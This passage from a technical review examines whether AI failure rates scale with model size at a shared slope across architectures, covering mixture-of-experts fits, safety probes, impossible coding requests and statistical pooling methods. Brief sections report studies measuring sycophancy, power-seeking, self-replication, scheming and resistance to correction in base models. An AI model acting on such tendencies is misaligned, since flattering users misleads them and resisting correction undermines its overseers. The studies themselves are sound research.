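L = A · D₁^(−α₁) · D₂^(−α₂ + α₃ log D₁) + E

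where D₁ is the number of tokens used to train the dense model, D₂ is the number used after upcycling, and E is the floor. For models built from a dense network of 100 million parameters, the exponents were:

| Experts | Active per token | α₁ | α₂ | α₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.01 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.008 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.008 |

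Doubling the number of experts hardly changed the exponents, but activating two experts instead of one reduced both α₁ and α₂ by about a third. The number of active experts alone therefore appears to change how quickly a model learns from more data.

α₂ is not the slope that any of these models actually had, though. The last term in the exponent reduces it as the dense model receives more training. The logarithm is natural, so with D₁ at 2.3 billion tokens the reduction is about 0.22 for one active expert and 0.17 for two. That leaves slopes of roughly −0.08 and −0.03. The published values of α₃ have only one significant digit, and the rounding alone could change the first of these by 0.1. The table therefore can't establish how far the real slopes differ, or even which is steeper. It also relates loss to training tokens, not failure rate to parameters.

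Liew and colleagues also fitted exponents for model size, using a law that adds separate terms for size and data. The size exponent was 0.116 for dense models, 0.080 for mixtures of experts trained from scratch and 0.112 for upcycled ones. All three fits used the same floor and the models shared a dataset, so differences in floor or dataset cannot explain the flatter slope of the mixtures trained from scratch.

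The coefficients might explain the difference in slopes. The size term is the loss due to a model being too small. When the dense version has 1 billion parameters, this term is 1.11 for dense models and 1.34 for mixtures trained from scratch. The fit probably assigned some of the loss to the wrong term, since these values would otherwise mean that a model with eight copies of each feed-forward block loses more from being small than a model with one. The data exponents support this explanation because they differ in the opposite direction, at 0.088 for dense models and 0.161 for mixtures trained from scratch. An exponent from one term is poor evidence about an architecture when the fit can shift loss between that term and another.

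Another experiment by Liew and colleagues avoids part of this problem by fixing the amount of data. They upcycled four dense models into mixture-of-experts models with 4 to 32 experts, of which one, two or four were active, and allowed the exponent for active parameters to depend on sparsity, the ratio of total to active parameters. The fitted exponent was 0.30 when every expert was active and about 0.33 in the sparsest design, which had 32 experts and one active. A tenfold increase in active parameters therefore reduces the reducible loss to 50% of its former value in the first case and 47% in the second, a negligible difference for most forecasts. Both exponents are much larger than the 0.112 from the law with separate terms, which again shows how strongly the form of the fit affects the result.

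### Safety probes in five model families

Published model families show larger differences in slope, but it is harder to attribute them to architecture. Wu and Wei fitted their first law to seven Qwen2.5 models and then tested 13 models from four other families. The task was to tell true factual statements from false ones that differed only in the answer. Each probe learned from up to a million labelled examples. To convert the change per doubling into a slope, take its base-2 logarithm:

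| Family | Sizes measured | Largest ÷ smallest | Error multiplied by, per doubling | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 4 | 12 | 0.76 | −0.40 |
| Gemma-4 | 4 | 6.1 | 0.79 | −0.34 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 | 147 | 0.86 | −0.22 |
| OLMo-3 | 2 | 4.4 | 0.89 | −0.17 |
| Ministral-3 | 3 | 3.6 | 0.93 | −0.10 |

The four new families have two to four sizes each, which leaves their slopes uncertain. OLMo-3 has only two, and a line always fits two points perfectly, so its fit is no evidence of a power law. Wu and Wei trained each probe with three random seeds and used the variation to calculate intervals for the slopes. For Ministral-3, the 90% interval runs from −0.14 to −0.07. These intervals account for noise in training the probe but not for the chance that a particular model is unusually good or bad for its size.

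Wu and Wei measured that second kind of noise by fitting lines to subsets of the Qwen2.5 series:

| Adjacent Qwen2.5 sizes in the fit | Range of slopes |
|---|---|
| 2 | −0.57 to +0.08 |
| 3 | −0.28 to −0.10 |
| 4 | −0.25 to −0.17 |
| All 7 | −0.22 |

Measuring only two adjacent sizes in one family can therefore produce nearly any slope in the comparison. The slopes of OLMo-3 and Ministral-3 are within the range of Qwen2.5 subsets that cover a similar span of sizes, so noise could explain why they differ from Qwen2.5. Qwen3.5 and Gemma-4 have steeper slopes than any comparable subset. They were also the steepest with a simpler probe that reads one layer at the last token, at −0.47 and −0.46, compared with −0.28 for Qwen2.5. Noise alone doesn't convincingly explain the slopes of these two families, unless their individual models vary much more than Qwen2.5's do.

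Gemma-4's different slope may be due to how size was defined. Its smallest model, E2B, is named for its roughly 2 billion "effective" parameters, but Wu and Wei counted every parameter they loaded, including large embedding tables, which gives about 5 billion. Counting it as 2 billion would stretch the horizontal axis and flatten the slope between the smallest and largest models to about −0.22, the same as for Qwen2.5. Neither count is wrong, so a difference in slope that depends on which one is used isn't strong evidence that one design uses capacity better.

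Only Qwen3.5, a hybrid, differs in its basic kind of layer from the other four models, which are all transformers. The transformers' slopes alone range from −0.34 to −0.10, so most of the spread occurs within one broad architecture. Qwen3.5's slope is only slightly steeper than the steepest transformer's, and its different training data could account for that.

Results on other tasks make an architectural explanation even less likely. When the probe had to judge whether content violated a policy, Gemma-4 had a slope of only −0.04, much flatter than Qwen2.5's −0.16. If Gemma-4's design simply made better use of capacity, its slope should not be among the steepest on one task and the flattest on another.

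Wu and Wei have some of the measurements needed for a better test. They trained the simpler probe on three sizes of Nemotron-H (4 to 47 billion parameters), a hybrid of Mamba and attention layers, but left these models out of their scaling results. Calculating a slope for Nemotron-H would show whether a second hybrid family also has a steep slope.

### Token ranking in four transformer families

Yue and colleagues provide a useful comparison because all four of their families, GPT-2, OPT, Pythia and Qwen2.5, are transformers. If p is the share of tokens for which a model ranks the correct next token first, these are the slopes of their power laws for −log p on six kinds of text:

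| Text | GPT-2 | OPT | Pythia | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian legal documents | −0.066 | −0.066 | −0.074 | −0.096 |
| Web pages (C4) | −0.049 | −0.055 | −0.063 | −0.062 |
| Code from GitHub | −0.076 | −0.096 | −0.134 | −0.118 |
| Multi-step questions (HotpotQA) | −0.058 | −0.054 | −0.066 | −0.070 |
| Programming tasks (HumanEval) | −0.123 | −0.094 | −0.091 | −0.122 |
| Wikipedia | −0.056 | −0.067 | −0.079 | −0.077 |

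The failure rate f is 1 − p. Models often rank the wrong token first, so −log p is not close to f here. To find the slope of the failure rate itself, multiply the slope in the table by

−(1 − f) · ln(1 − f) / f

At a failure rate of 50%, this factor is 0.69. The slopes for legal documents would then range from about −0.05 to −0.07, instead of −0.066 to −0.096.

On the legal documents, Qwen2.5's slope is about 45% steeper than GPT-2's. Over a hundredfold increase in size, −log p would fall to 64% of its initial value for Qwen2.5 and 74% for GPT-2. Scatter around the fitted lines doesn't obviously explain the difference, since R² is at least 0.98 for all four families on this text. But the ranking of families by slope changes with the text. Pythia is the steepest on GitHub code and the flattest on HumanEval, which is also code. If small differences between these transformers determined the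 slope, the ranking should be more stable.

The definition of failure changes the slope more than the choice of model family does. If a prediction counts as a success whenever the correct token is among the model's top 100 choices, the slope doubles to −0.196 for Qwen2.5 on legal documents and to −0.135 for GPT-2.

On GitHub code, the steepest transformer family has a slope 76% larger than the flattest, though both share the same basic design. A difference that large between a transformer family and a recurrent family could easily have the same causes, such as training data, so it would not be enough to show that architecture affects the slope. A random-slope model, which estimates how much true slopes vary around their average, would have to separate the variation between architectures from the variation among transformers.

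## The case that failure rates follow no single law

The third view starts from the kind of instability that Yue and colleagues found among transformers. Comparing slopes across architectures requires each architecture to have a stable slope, and on many tasks a single architecture doesn't have one. Supporters of this view accept that failures usually become rarer as models grow, but doubt that one number can describe how fast.

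### Different kinds of failure

A coding assistant can fail by accepting a request that nobody could fulfil. Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, wrote 270 requests to expose such failures and gave them to 17 open-weight models with 6.7 to 671 billion parameters. Some requests contradict a theorem, such as one for an exact count of the distinct items in a stream using constant memory. Others name a plausible software package that nobody ever published. A model fails if it writes code based on something that doesn't exist or can't work, instead of pointing out the problem.

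| Requests | Up to 7B (4 models) | 14B to 32B (8 models) | 80B and above (5 models) | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical impossibilities | 84% | 49% | 32% | −0.28 |
| Plausible invented entities | 88% | 71% | 61% | −0.10 |
| Of these, npm (JavaScript) and Rust packages | 100% | 90% | 85% | −0.05 |
| All requests, including misspelled names and other traps | 77% | 51% | 40% | −0.19 |

The slopes connect the smallest and largest groups at their geometric mean sizes, about 7 and 230 billion parameters. The same models improved more than twice as fast on theoretical impossibilities as on invented entities. A likely reason is that textbooks state the theorems, so a larger model is more likely to have learned them, while no text lists the packages that don't exist.

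The individual slopes are rough estimates. The five largest models are all mixtures of experts and average only about 1.5 times as many active parameters as the four smallest, which are dense. They are also newer, and Dasu and colleagues ran them at full precision but compressed the smaller models' weights to 4 bits. However, these differences apply to both kinds of request, so they don't easily explain why one improved more than the other. The choice of axis explains part of the gap. On the logit scale the slopes are −0.69 and −0.44, so their ratio falls from 2.6 to 1.6.

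Two of the models, gpt-oss 20B and 120B, share a family and a training recipe, so comparing them is a cleaner test of the effect of size. The larger model failed on 26% of the theoretical impossibilities and the smaller on 30%, a difference of about five requests out of 118. On invented entities, they failed 80% and 79% of the time. Much of the steep slope for theoretical impossibilities may therefore come from newer training methods.

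Differences in the wording and content of requests explained 34% of the variance in outcomes, while differences between models explained 15%. The overall slope of −0.19 therefore depends partly on how many requests of each kind the researchers happened to write.

Held and colleagues studied differences of this sort under better control. Their 255 transformers share one design, and 85 of them trained on each of three datasets, with compute budgets from 10^18 to 10^20 operations. In terms of compute F, their ratio of two errors is

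G(F) = E₁(F)/E₂(F) = γ · F^(Δβ)

where γ is the initial gap and Δβ is negative if the first error falls faster.

On one of the datasets, loss on science and engineering questions fell from 2.45 to 1.56 over the whole range of compute, while loss on humanities questions fell from 3.16 to a projected 1.61. The slopes were about −0.10 and −0.15 per tenfold increase in compute, even though the models and training data were identical. The measure of scale mattered as well. In tests on regional varieties of English, making the models larger changed the gaps between varieties, but training a model of fixed size on more text left the varieties' scaling lines almost parallel.

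The same study also tested statements about risky behaviour, recording the probability that a model gave to the risky answer, which measures tendency rather than failure rate. Agreement with statements about self-improvement, gaining influence and self-replication rose with compute on all three datasets. Agreement with statements about scheming and incorrigibility (resistance to correction) stayed flat or fell. The declines were at most 0.39 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute, and the models were small and had no safety training. The result is good evidence that the trends diverge during pretraining, but weak evidence about how deployed assistants behave.

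In the Qwen2.5 family, the rates of different kinds of failure diverged as the models grew. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) tested models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, before any corrective training. False answers fell from 53% to 12% with size, while sycophancy, the share of answers that matched a view the user had just stated, rose from 61% to 96%. Risky answers to questions about power-seeking and similar dispositions stayed between 37% and 48%. On log-log axes, a line from the smallest model to the largest has a slope of about −0.30 for false answers and +0.09 for sycophancy. The smallest model's rate of false answers was close to the 50% expected from guessing on two-choice questions, so the slope for false answers partly reflects the size at which the models became able to do the task. Even so, no single slope could describe all three kinds of failure in this family.

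### How a mixture of failures bends the line

A benchmark that counts several kinds of failure together can show a changing slope even if each kind follows a perfect power law. In a constructed example, a model has two kinds of failure that never occur on the same item. Each affects 4% of items at 1 billion parameters. One has a slope of −0.5 and the other a slope of −0.1.

| Parameters | Failures with slope −0.5 | Failures with slope −0.1 | Total | Local slope of the total |
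|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 40% | 6.3% | 46% | −0.45 |
| 1 billion | 4% | 4% | 8% | −0.30 |
| 100 billion | 0.4% | 2.5% | 2.9% | −0.15 |

The local slope, which is the steepness of the curve at one model size, is the average of the slopes for the two kinds of failure, weighted by each kind's share of the remaining failures. Small models mostly make failures that scale removes quickly. In large models those failures are nearly gone, so the failures that scale removes slowly determine the slope.

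Suppose that two architectures both follow this law exactly. One research group measures the first architecture at 10 million and 1 billion parameters and finds a slope of −0.38. Another measures the second at 1 billion and 100 billion and finds a slope of −0.22. Anyone who compared the published slopes would conclude that the first architecture scales much better, although the two scale identically. Extending the first group's line to 100 billion parameters would give a failure rate of 1.4%, less than half the true 2.9%.

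Canale proves a general version of this result. Let f be a sum of power laws a_r · N^(α_r), where r labels the kind of failure and every a_r is positive. Let w_r be the share of f that comes from kind r. The local slope s and its rate of change are then

s = Σ w_r · α_r and ds/d ln N = Σ w_r · (α_r − s)²

The second expression is the variance of the slopes, weighted by share. It can't be negative, so s never decreases and approaches the largest exponent in the sum. For failures that become rarer, the largest exponent is the one closest to zero, so the line flattens. In the constructed example, the variance at 1 billion parameters is 0.04, which flattens the slope by about 0.09 over the next tenfold increase. A straight line fitted to small models therefore underestimates the failure rate of every larger model. If one kind of failure becomes more common with size, as sycophancy did in Qwen2.5,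 the total can fall at first and then rise.

The exponents that Canale measured describe how the compute needed to correct a model grows with its size, N, rather than how its failure rate changes. Canale trained each model against one kind of failure until the failure rate fell below a target, and recorded the compute used. The compute grew as N^0.60 for making Pythia text classifiers robust to adversarial attacks. For Qwen2.5, it grew as N^0.48 for risky dispositions and N^0.89 for sycophancy, and was almost constant, at N^(−0.05), for false answers. The interval for the sycophancy exponent, 0.52 to 1.27, was too wide to show whether compute grows more slowly than model size.

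These exponents can't be used to estimate how failure rates change with model size. Risky dispositions were about equally common at every size, but larger models took more compute to correct. Sycophancy became more common with size, but the largest models needed no more training examples to correct it than the small ones, at least after Canale repeated an erratic run at 72 billion parameters.

The effort exponents show how much the size range can matter in real data. For false answers, the exponent was −0.05 across all Qwen2.5 sizes but 0.63 across those with at least 7 billion parameters, though the second figure is uncertain and comes from an analysis that Canale added after seeing the results. When Canale repeated the experiment on Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion parameters, the exponent was −0.53. Most of the apparent disagreement with the Qwen2.5 figure of −0.05 came from comparing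 different size ranges. Across Qwen2.5 models of up to 14 billion parameters, the exponent was −0.41, and the remaining difference between the families was well within the margin of error.

### Disputes over the shape of the curve

Some researchers doubt that the curve is a power law at all, even for a single kind of failure. Mahapatra, Roy and Garain (2025), in *Factual Inconsistency in Data-to-Text Generation Scales Exponentially with LLM Size*, studied models that turn tables and other structured data into sentences. They fine-tuned models from three transformer families (Pythia, OPT and BLOOM) on five datasets and used automatic checkers to score how far each output departed from its input. They then compared two laws:

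f = A · N^α + B and f = C · e^(βN) + D

where α and β are negative when inconsistency falls with size. Both laws level off at a constant, B or D. Above that constant, the exponential law removes the same proportion of errors with each additional billion parameters, rather than with each tenfold increase in size. Suppose that each additional billion halves the errors above the constant. On log-log axes, the slope of this part is −0.69 at 1 billion parameters and −6.9 at 10 billion. If the exponential law is right, there is no fixed slope for architectures to share, and further growth soon stops helping.

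The researchers tested how well each law predicted held-out data, whether it fitted better than a flat line, and which of the two laws fitted better. Using a checker called AlignScore, they preferred the exponential law in nine of ten comparisons for OPT and Pythia. The exception was OPT on ViGGO, a dataset about video games. For BLOOM, one or both laws fitted no better than a flat line on most datasets.

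The study is weak evidence for a new law because it fitted laws with three constants to only five to eight models per family. For OPT on one dataset of Wikipedia tables, the loss on held-out data was above 2,800 for the exponential law and 64 for the power law. The inconsistency score always lies between 0 and 1, so neither law can have predicted it well, yet the final test still favoured the exponential. The study is more convincing as evidence that five to eight models are too few to reliably identify the shape of a curve.

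For invented scholarly references, *Predictable Confabulations* fits an S-shaped curve that depends on the topic as well as the model:

q = σ(a · log₁₀ P + b · log₁₀ S + c)

Here q scores how well the references match real publications, P is the parameter count, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ is the logistic function, which keeps q between 0 and 1. S is a rough measure of how often the topic appears in training data. The proposed explanation is that stored facts interfere with each other, much as features do in Liu and Gore's theory. A common topic leaves a stronger signal, and a larger model has less interference. The formula explained 60% of the variance across 16 dense models and 24 topics, and between 74% and 94% within each of the four families.

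If q is a model's score, its failure rate is 1 − q. If a model scores 0.8 on a well-known topic and 0.1 on an obscure one, and its logit slope is the same for both, then the slope of its failure rate on log-log axes is eight times as steep for the well-known topic. Some disagreements about slope would therefore disappear if researchers used the logit, but others would remain because the model families fit better with their own constants than with shared ones.

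A floor changes the shape in another way. In a mixture of failures, it is simply a kind with a slope of zero. *Not All Error Yields to Scale* fits the errors of vision-language models with

L = e + A/N^α + B/R^β

where e is the floor, N is the size of the language part of the model and R is the number of tokens that represent the image. The researchers fitted the law separately to perception and reasoning questions for five model series on four benchmarks. A third of the reasoning fits had a floor of at least 20%, while about half had one of 1% or less. For perception, the shares were 20% and 72%. The same models therefore seem to approach zero error on some tasks and to stop far above it on others.

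Individual questions show the same pattern. For 31% of question and model-series pairs, accuracy averaged below 20% across all the sizes and image resolutions tested. But no model's language part exceeded 72 billion parameters, so "never improves" applies only within that range. A wrong answer in the benchmark's key would also put a permanent floor under the failure rate, one caused by the benchmark rather than the architecture.

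The exponents in these fits are hard to estimate because a floor is easily mistaken for a flatter slope. Three of the eight estimates of α for the QwenVL family stopped at 10, the highest value the search allowed. Among estimates that didn't reach a limit, the median was 0.59 for QwenVL and 0.19 for InternVL. With these medians, a tenfold increase in N would leave 26% of the size-dependent error for QwenVL and 65% for InternVL, which is a large difference for a forecaster. The paper still describes the two families as agreeing on α because their values of β differ far more.

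### Trends that change with the measurement

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) makes the broadest case against task-level scaling laws. It re-examines 46 tasks from a 2024 study that related task performance to validation loss, the loss on text kept out of training. Performance on only 18 tasks (39%) improved smoothly enough to follow a straight line after a simple transformation. On the others, performance was noisy, showed no trend, reversed direction, got worse with scale or jumped suddenly.

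Even a smooth trend could depend on an arbitrary choice of validation text. The models had trained on different collections of web text, such as C4 and RedPajama, so comparing them required a common validation text. On CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, the RedPajama models seemed to improve sooner when the validation text was C4, but the C4 models seemed better when it was computer code. The models and their CoQA scores were the same in both comparisons; only the horizontal axis had changed. Parameter count avoids this particular problem, although researchers can define it in more than one way, as with Gemma-4.

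Lourie and colleagues also compared the 2024 results with those of a second project that shared some tasks. Performance on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in one project but followed a clean trend in the other, which used a different number of answer choices. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in the second project only because that project's models covered too narrow a range of losses.

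These examples suggest that better measurement could reveal regular trends in some of the irregular tasks. Held and colleagues found the same when they changed the format of MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. Scale explained 28% of the variance in loss when they scored models on only the letter of the answer, and 61% when they scored the letter together with the full text of the answer. The best accuracy hardly changed. Lourie and colleagues accept that better techniques may overcome the problems they describe, and limit their claim to current practice. The 39% therefore describes tasks as they are measured now, not how many have a stable slope in principle. It is still a good reason not to assume a straight line for a task that nobody has plotted.

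### Comparing like with like

Someone who believes in a shared slope can accept most of this evidence by claiming only that architectures share a slope for one kind of failure, measured over one range of sizes, with a floor in the fitted law. This narrower claim would remove the false difference in the constructed example and allow sycophancy and false answers to have different slopes within each architecture.

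Separating the kinds of failure is the most important of these conditions, because a common size range isn't enough. Suppose another architecture has the same two slopes as the constructed example, but only 2% of its items fail in the first way at 1 billion parameters, instead of 4%. Its overall slope at that size is −0.23 rather than −0.30. The two architectures have the same slope for each kind of failure, but their overall slopes differ because one already makes fewer of the easy mistakes.

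It is hard to know how finely to divide failures, however. Dasu and colleagues treat invented packages and programming interfaces as one kind, but the models they tested accepted 94% of the invented npm packages and only 33% of the invented Java interfaces. In the vision-language study, the skill a question required explained 37% of the variance in floors and the type of image explained 8%, so more than half came from particular combinations of skill and image type or from noise. Finer divisions also leave fewer test items in each kind. Dasu and colleagues had 22 requests for invented npm and Rust packages, so if a model failed on 85% of them, the standard error of its failure rate would be about 8 percentage points.

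Canale recommends reporting the slopes between adjacent model sizes alongside the overall fit, which helps to diagnose whether a failure rate is a mixture, or sum, of power laws. The slopes of a mixture can only become flatter as models grow. The slopes of Haller and colleagues' DeltaNet models became steeper, so a mixture can't explain their curve, though noise or scores close to chance could. Their data also can't test a law with a floor, because such a law has three constants and can usually fit the three measured points exactly.

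## Pooling slopes from a few architectures

Suppose a research group measures one kind of failure in several architectures over the same range of model sizes and fits a line to each. The slopes will differ at least a little because every measurement contains noise. To forecast the slope for a new architecture, the group has to combine these slopes into one estimate, which statisticians call pooling, and decide how far the new slope could be from that estimate. The four common ways to pool depend on different assumptions about what architectures share.

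In the formulas below, y is the base-10 logarithm of the failure rate, x is the base-10 logarithm of the parameter count, j labels the architecture, i labels a model within it, and e is noise.

### One line through all the points

The simplest method ignores architecture and fits

y_ij = a + b · x_ij + e_ij

This works if all architectures lie on one curve. If they don't, the slope absorbs part of the difference in height between them, as in this constructed example:

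| Architecture | Parameters | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| First | 100 million | 40% |
| First | 1 billion | 20% |
| Second | 10 billion | 5% |
| Second | 100 billion | 2.5% |

Within each architecture, a tenfold increase in size halves the failure rate, so both slopes are −0.30. The second architecture fails half as often as the first at any given size, so its line is 0.3 lower in log10 failure rate. A single least-squares line through the four points has a slope of −0.42. Its R² is 0.98, so the fit looks good, but the line predicts a failure rate of 2.3% for the first architecture at 100 billion parameters, when the true rate is 5%.

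The error in the pooled slope is δ · c, where δ is the gap between the two lines (here −0.3) and c measures how strongly architecture is associated with size (here 0.4). If the second architecture were worse than the first by the same amount, the pooled slope would be −0.18. The error is zero only if the lines coincide or architecture and size are unrelated in the sample. They are often related among published models. In Dasu and colleagues' study of coding requests, for example, the largest models were all mixtures of experts and the smallest were all dense.

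*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) shows how fragile such a line can be. The paper measures how strongly small models acting as agents tend to repeat a tool call that has just failed. In a line fitted to models from several families, the effect shrinks with size and disappears at 37.6 billion parameters. Leaving out one model at a time moves that point to anywhere between 20 and 79 billion. The paper therefore treats the pooled line as descriptive and bases its claim about scale on comparisons within a family.

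### A shared slope with separate intercepts

The next method gives each architecture its own height but keeps one slope:

y_ij = a_j + b · x_ij + e_ij

In the constructed example, this recovers the correct slope of −0.30. The estimate of b is an average of the slopes within each architecture, weighted by the spread of that architecture's sizes, Σ(x_ij − x̄_j)², where x̄_j is the architecture's average x. An architecture with models at 100 million, 1 billion, 10 billion and 100 billion parameters counts ten times as much as one with models at 1 and 10 billion. If the slopes differ, the "shared" slope mostly reflects the architecture with the widest range of sizes.

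To check the assumption, a researcher adds an interaction between architecture and scale, which lets each slope deviate from the common one by d_j:

y_ij = a_j + (b + d_j) · x_ij + e_ij

One of the deviations has to be fixed at zero, so that b is the slope of a reference architecture. An F-test then compares the squared errors of the two models. With k architectures and n models in total, and with RSS₀ and RSS₁ as the sums of squared errors without and with the interaction,

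F = [(RSS₀ − RSS₁)/(k − 1)] / [RSS₁/(n − 2k)]

If each architecture has only two sizes, n equals 2k, so the separate lines pass through every point and no test is possible. With four architectures and three sizes each, the test has 4 degrees of freedom for estimating noise, and F must exceed 6.6 to be significant at the 5% level. With twelve sizes each, the threshold falls to 2.8. A non-significant interaction in a small study is therefore weak evidence that the slopes are equal. Showing that they are equal to within a chosen margin requires an equivalence test.

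The joint law that Schwethelm and colleagues fitted to looped transformers also has shared exponents. It fits all four designs about equally well, with a typical error between 0.009 and 0.011 nats for each design and an average error within 0.006 nats of zero. However, an average error near zero doesn't rule out a wrong slope, because the law's predictions could be too high for a design's small models and too low for its large ones. Plotting each design's errors against model size would be a better check.

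Even a perfect interaction test covers only the architectures in the data. It treats their slopes as fixed numbers and does not estimate how much a new architecture's slope might differ.

### Random slopes

A mixed model does provide that estimate. It treats the architectures as a sample from a larger population:

y_ij = (a + u_j) + (b + v_j) · x_ij + e_ij

Here b is the average slope in the population, and u_j and v_j are the deviations of architecture j from the average intercept and slope. The model assumes that the v_j follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation τ. (Liu and Gore use τ for training time, which is unrelated.) If τ is zero, all architectures have the same slope.

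The mixed model also pulls each architecture's estimated slope towards the average, more strongly when that architecture's data are noisy. This is sensible, since an extreme slope estimated from two or three language models is probably extreme partly by chance. As a result, the slopes from a mixed model are closer together than those from separate fits.

Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026), in *INCLUDE-2.0*, used such a model to study model families. *INCLUDE-2.0* is a benchmark of more than 220,000 multiple-choice exam questions in 91 languages. For questions whose answers don't depend on the country, such as those in mathematics, they modelled the log-odds of a correct answer. Each family had a random intercept and slope, and there were further random intercepts for languages and, in the main version, for individual questions. Reversing the sign turns their slopes into slopes for the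 logit of the failure rate:

| Family | Models | Slope (logit of failure rate) | Odds of failing multiplied by, per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | 2 | −0.08 | 0.83 |
| Aya Expanse | 2 | −0.28 | 0.52 |
| Qwen | 8 | −0.32 | 0.48 |
| Llama | 2 | −0.34 | 0.46 |
| Mistral | 2 | −0.42 | 0.38 |
| Gemma | 6 | −0.57 | 0.27 |

The steepest slope is seven times the flattest, and the slopes' standard deviation is 0.16, about half their mean. The true spread may be larger, because pooling has already pulled the estimates closer together. This seems to have happened with Apertus. Between its 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter models, accuracy on these questions rose only from 39.7% to 41.4%, and from 48.9% to 50.6% in English translation. Those gains correspond to a slope of about −0.03, rather than the pooled estimate of −0.08.

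All six families are transformers, so this variation occurs within one broad architecture. Some of it comes from how the researchers defined a family. Their Gemma group, for instance, mixes Gemma 3 models with a 7-billion-parameter model from the first Gemma generation, so its slope partly depends on differences between generations. Four of the families have only two models each, too few for a reliable slope.

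Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, applied random slopes on a much larger scale. They analysed more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking based on six benchmarks. Their model gives a random slope to each architecture, benchmark, contributor (the account behind a submission) and deployment type (such as chat models or merged models), and to combinations of these. They summarise the stability of the average slope as

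R = b² / (b² + total variance of the random slopes)

which would be 1 if the slope were the same everywhere. They found 0.53. The standard deviation of the slopes was 94% of their mean, and Hardy and colleagues conclude that an average scaling law would be misleading.

The 94% includes every source of variation, however, and architecture is only one of them:

| Source | Share of the variance in slopes |
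|---|---|
| Benchmark | 30% |
| Contributor | 17% |
| Architecture | 13% |
| Deployment type | 3% |
| Combinations of these | 37% |

Architecture alone accounts for a standard deviation of √0.13 × 94%, or about 34% of the mean slope. Including every combination that involves architecture raises the figure to 59%. The published variances imply an average gain of about 11 percentage points per tenfold increase in size. With the 34% figure, an architecture one standard deviation below average would gain about 7 points, and one the same distance above would gain about 15. That would still be a large difference for a forecaster, but much smaller than the headline figure suggests.

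Even the 34% probably overstates how much the basic design matters. Hardy and colleagues grouped models by base architecture and generation, which gave 119 groups in their main analysis. Their "architectures" are therefore closer to model families, which also differ in training data. They also modelled benchmark scores in percentage points rather than the logarithm of the failure rate, and this choice of scale may explain part of the variation between benchmarks.

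When Hardy and colleagues replaced the scores with an estimate of each model's general ability, a similar measure of reliability was much higher, at 0.97. This corresponds to a standard deviation of 18% of the mean slope. They caution that the two reliabilities are not directly interchangeable, and the second concerns stability across contributors and test questions rather than architectures. Still, the result suggests that much of the instability in the raw slopes comes from the benchmarks.

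Their variance estimates also depend on the assumption that an architecture's intercept is unrelated to its slope. This can be true at only one reference size, since lines with different slopes spread apart as models grow. They assume it holds at 1 billion parameters. When they dropped the assumption, the slope variance for contributors more than doubled, although the data were barely sufficient to fit this version. So even 4,000 models may not be enough to estimate these variances well when many are modified copies of the same few base models.

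### Meta-analysis of separate slopes

A researcher who has only published slopes and their standard errors can use random-effects meta-analysis, a method that medical researchers developed to combine clinical trials. Each architecture plays the part of one trial:

b_j = b + v_j + e_j

where b_j is the measured slope, v_j is the true deviation from the average, with standard deviation τ, and e_j is measurement error with a known standard error s_j. *An overview of meta-analytic methods for economic research* (2024) recommends random effects when an analyst wants to generalise beyond the studies at hand, and forecasting a new architecture is a case of that.

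The following constructed example has four architectures. The last two columns show how much each contributes to the average if all true slopes are equal and if they vary:

| Architecture | Slope | Standard error | Weight if slopes are equal | Weight if slopes vary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.30 | 0.03 | 40% | 35% |
| B | −0.27 | 0.04 | 23% | 24% |
| C | −0.34 | 0.05 | 14% | 17% |
| D | −0.22 | 0.04 | 23% | 24% |

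If the true slopes are equal, the best estimate weights each slope by w_j = 1/s_j²:

b̂ = Σ w_j · b_j / Σ w_j = −0.281

Cochran's Q then measures how far the slopes scatter around this average, relative to their standard errors:

Q = Σ w_j · (b_j − b̂)² = 4.19

With equal true slopes, Q would average k − 1 = 3, and noise alone would produce a value of at least 4.19 about 24% of the time. The test therefore finds no clear evidence that the slopes differ. The statistic I² expresses the excess as a proportion:

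I² = (Q − (k − 1)) / Q = 28%

This means that about 28% of the observed variation comes from real differences and the rest from noise. I² depends on the precision of the measurements, so it doesn't indicate how far apart the slopes are. For that the researcher needs τ, and the usual estimate is

τ² = (Q − (k − 1)) / (Σ w_j − Σ w_j² / Σ w_j) = 0.0006

which gives a τ of 0.025. As *An alternative measure for quantifying the heterogeneity in meta-analysis* (2024) points out, τ² is specific to the scale of measurement. A τ for slopes on the logarithmic axis is therefore not comparable with one for slopes on the logit axis.

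Adding τ² to each architecture's squared standard error gives new weights, 1/(s_j² + τ²), which are more equal. The random-effects mean is −0.280, almost the same as before, but its uncertainty is larger. With so few architectures, analysts often use the Hartung-Knapp method, which bases the standard error on the observed scatter of the slopes and multiplies it by a critical value from a t distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. This method gives a 95% confidence interval of −0.355 to −0.206.

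That interval describes the average slope of all architectures in the population. A forecaster needs the slope of one new architecture, which varies around the average, so the right range is a prediction interval:

b̂ ± t · √(τ² + SE²)

where SE is the standard error of the mean (0.023 here) and t comes from a distribution with k − 2 degrees of freedom. With four architectures, t is 4.30, and the interval runs from −0.425 to −0.136. Free software such as *pimeta* (2021), a package for the programming language R, calculates prediction intervals of this kind.

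If the fifth architecture fails on 20% of items at 1 billion parameters, the average slope gives a forecast of 5.5% at 100 billion. The prediction interval gives a range of 2.8% to 10.7% for that forecast. The confidence interval for the average slope gives 3.9% to 7.7%, which is far too narrow for forecasting a single new architecture.

The standard errors have to include all the noise, or the method will treat noise as real differences between architectures. Wu and Wei's intervals for safety probes, for example, left out the chance that one model is unusually good for its size. If the true standard errors are twice the reported ones, Q is four times too large.

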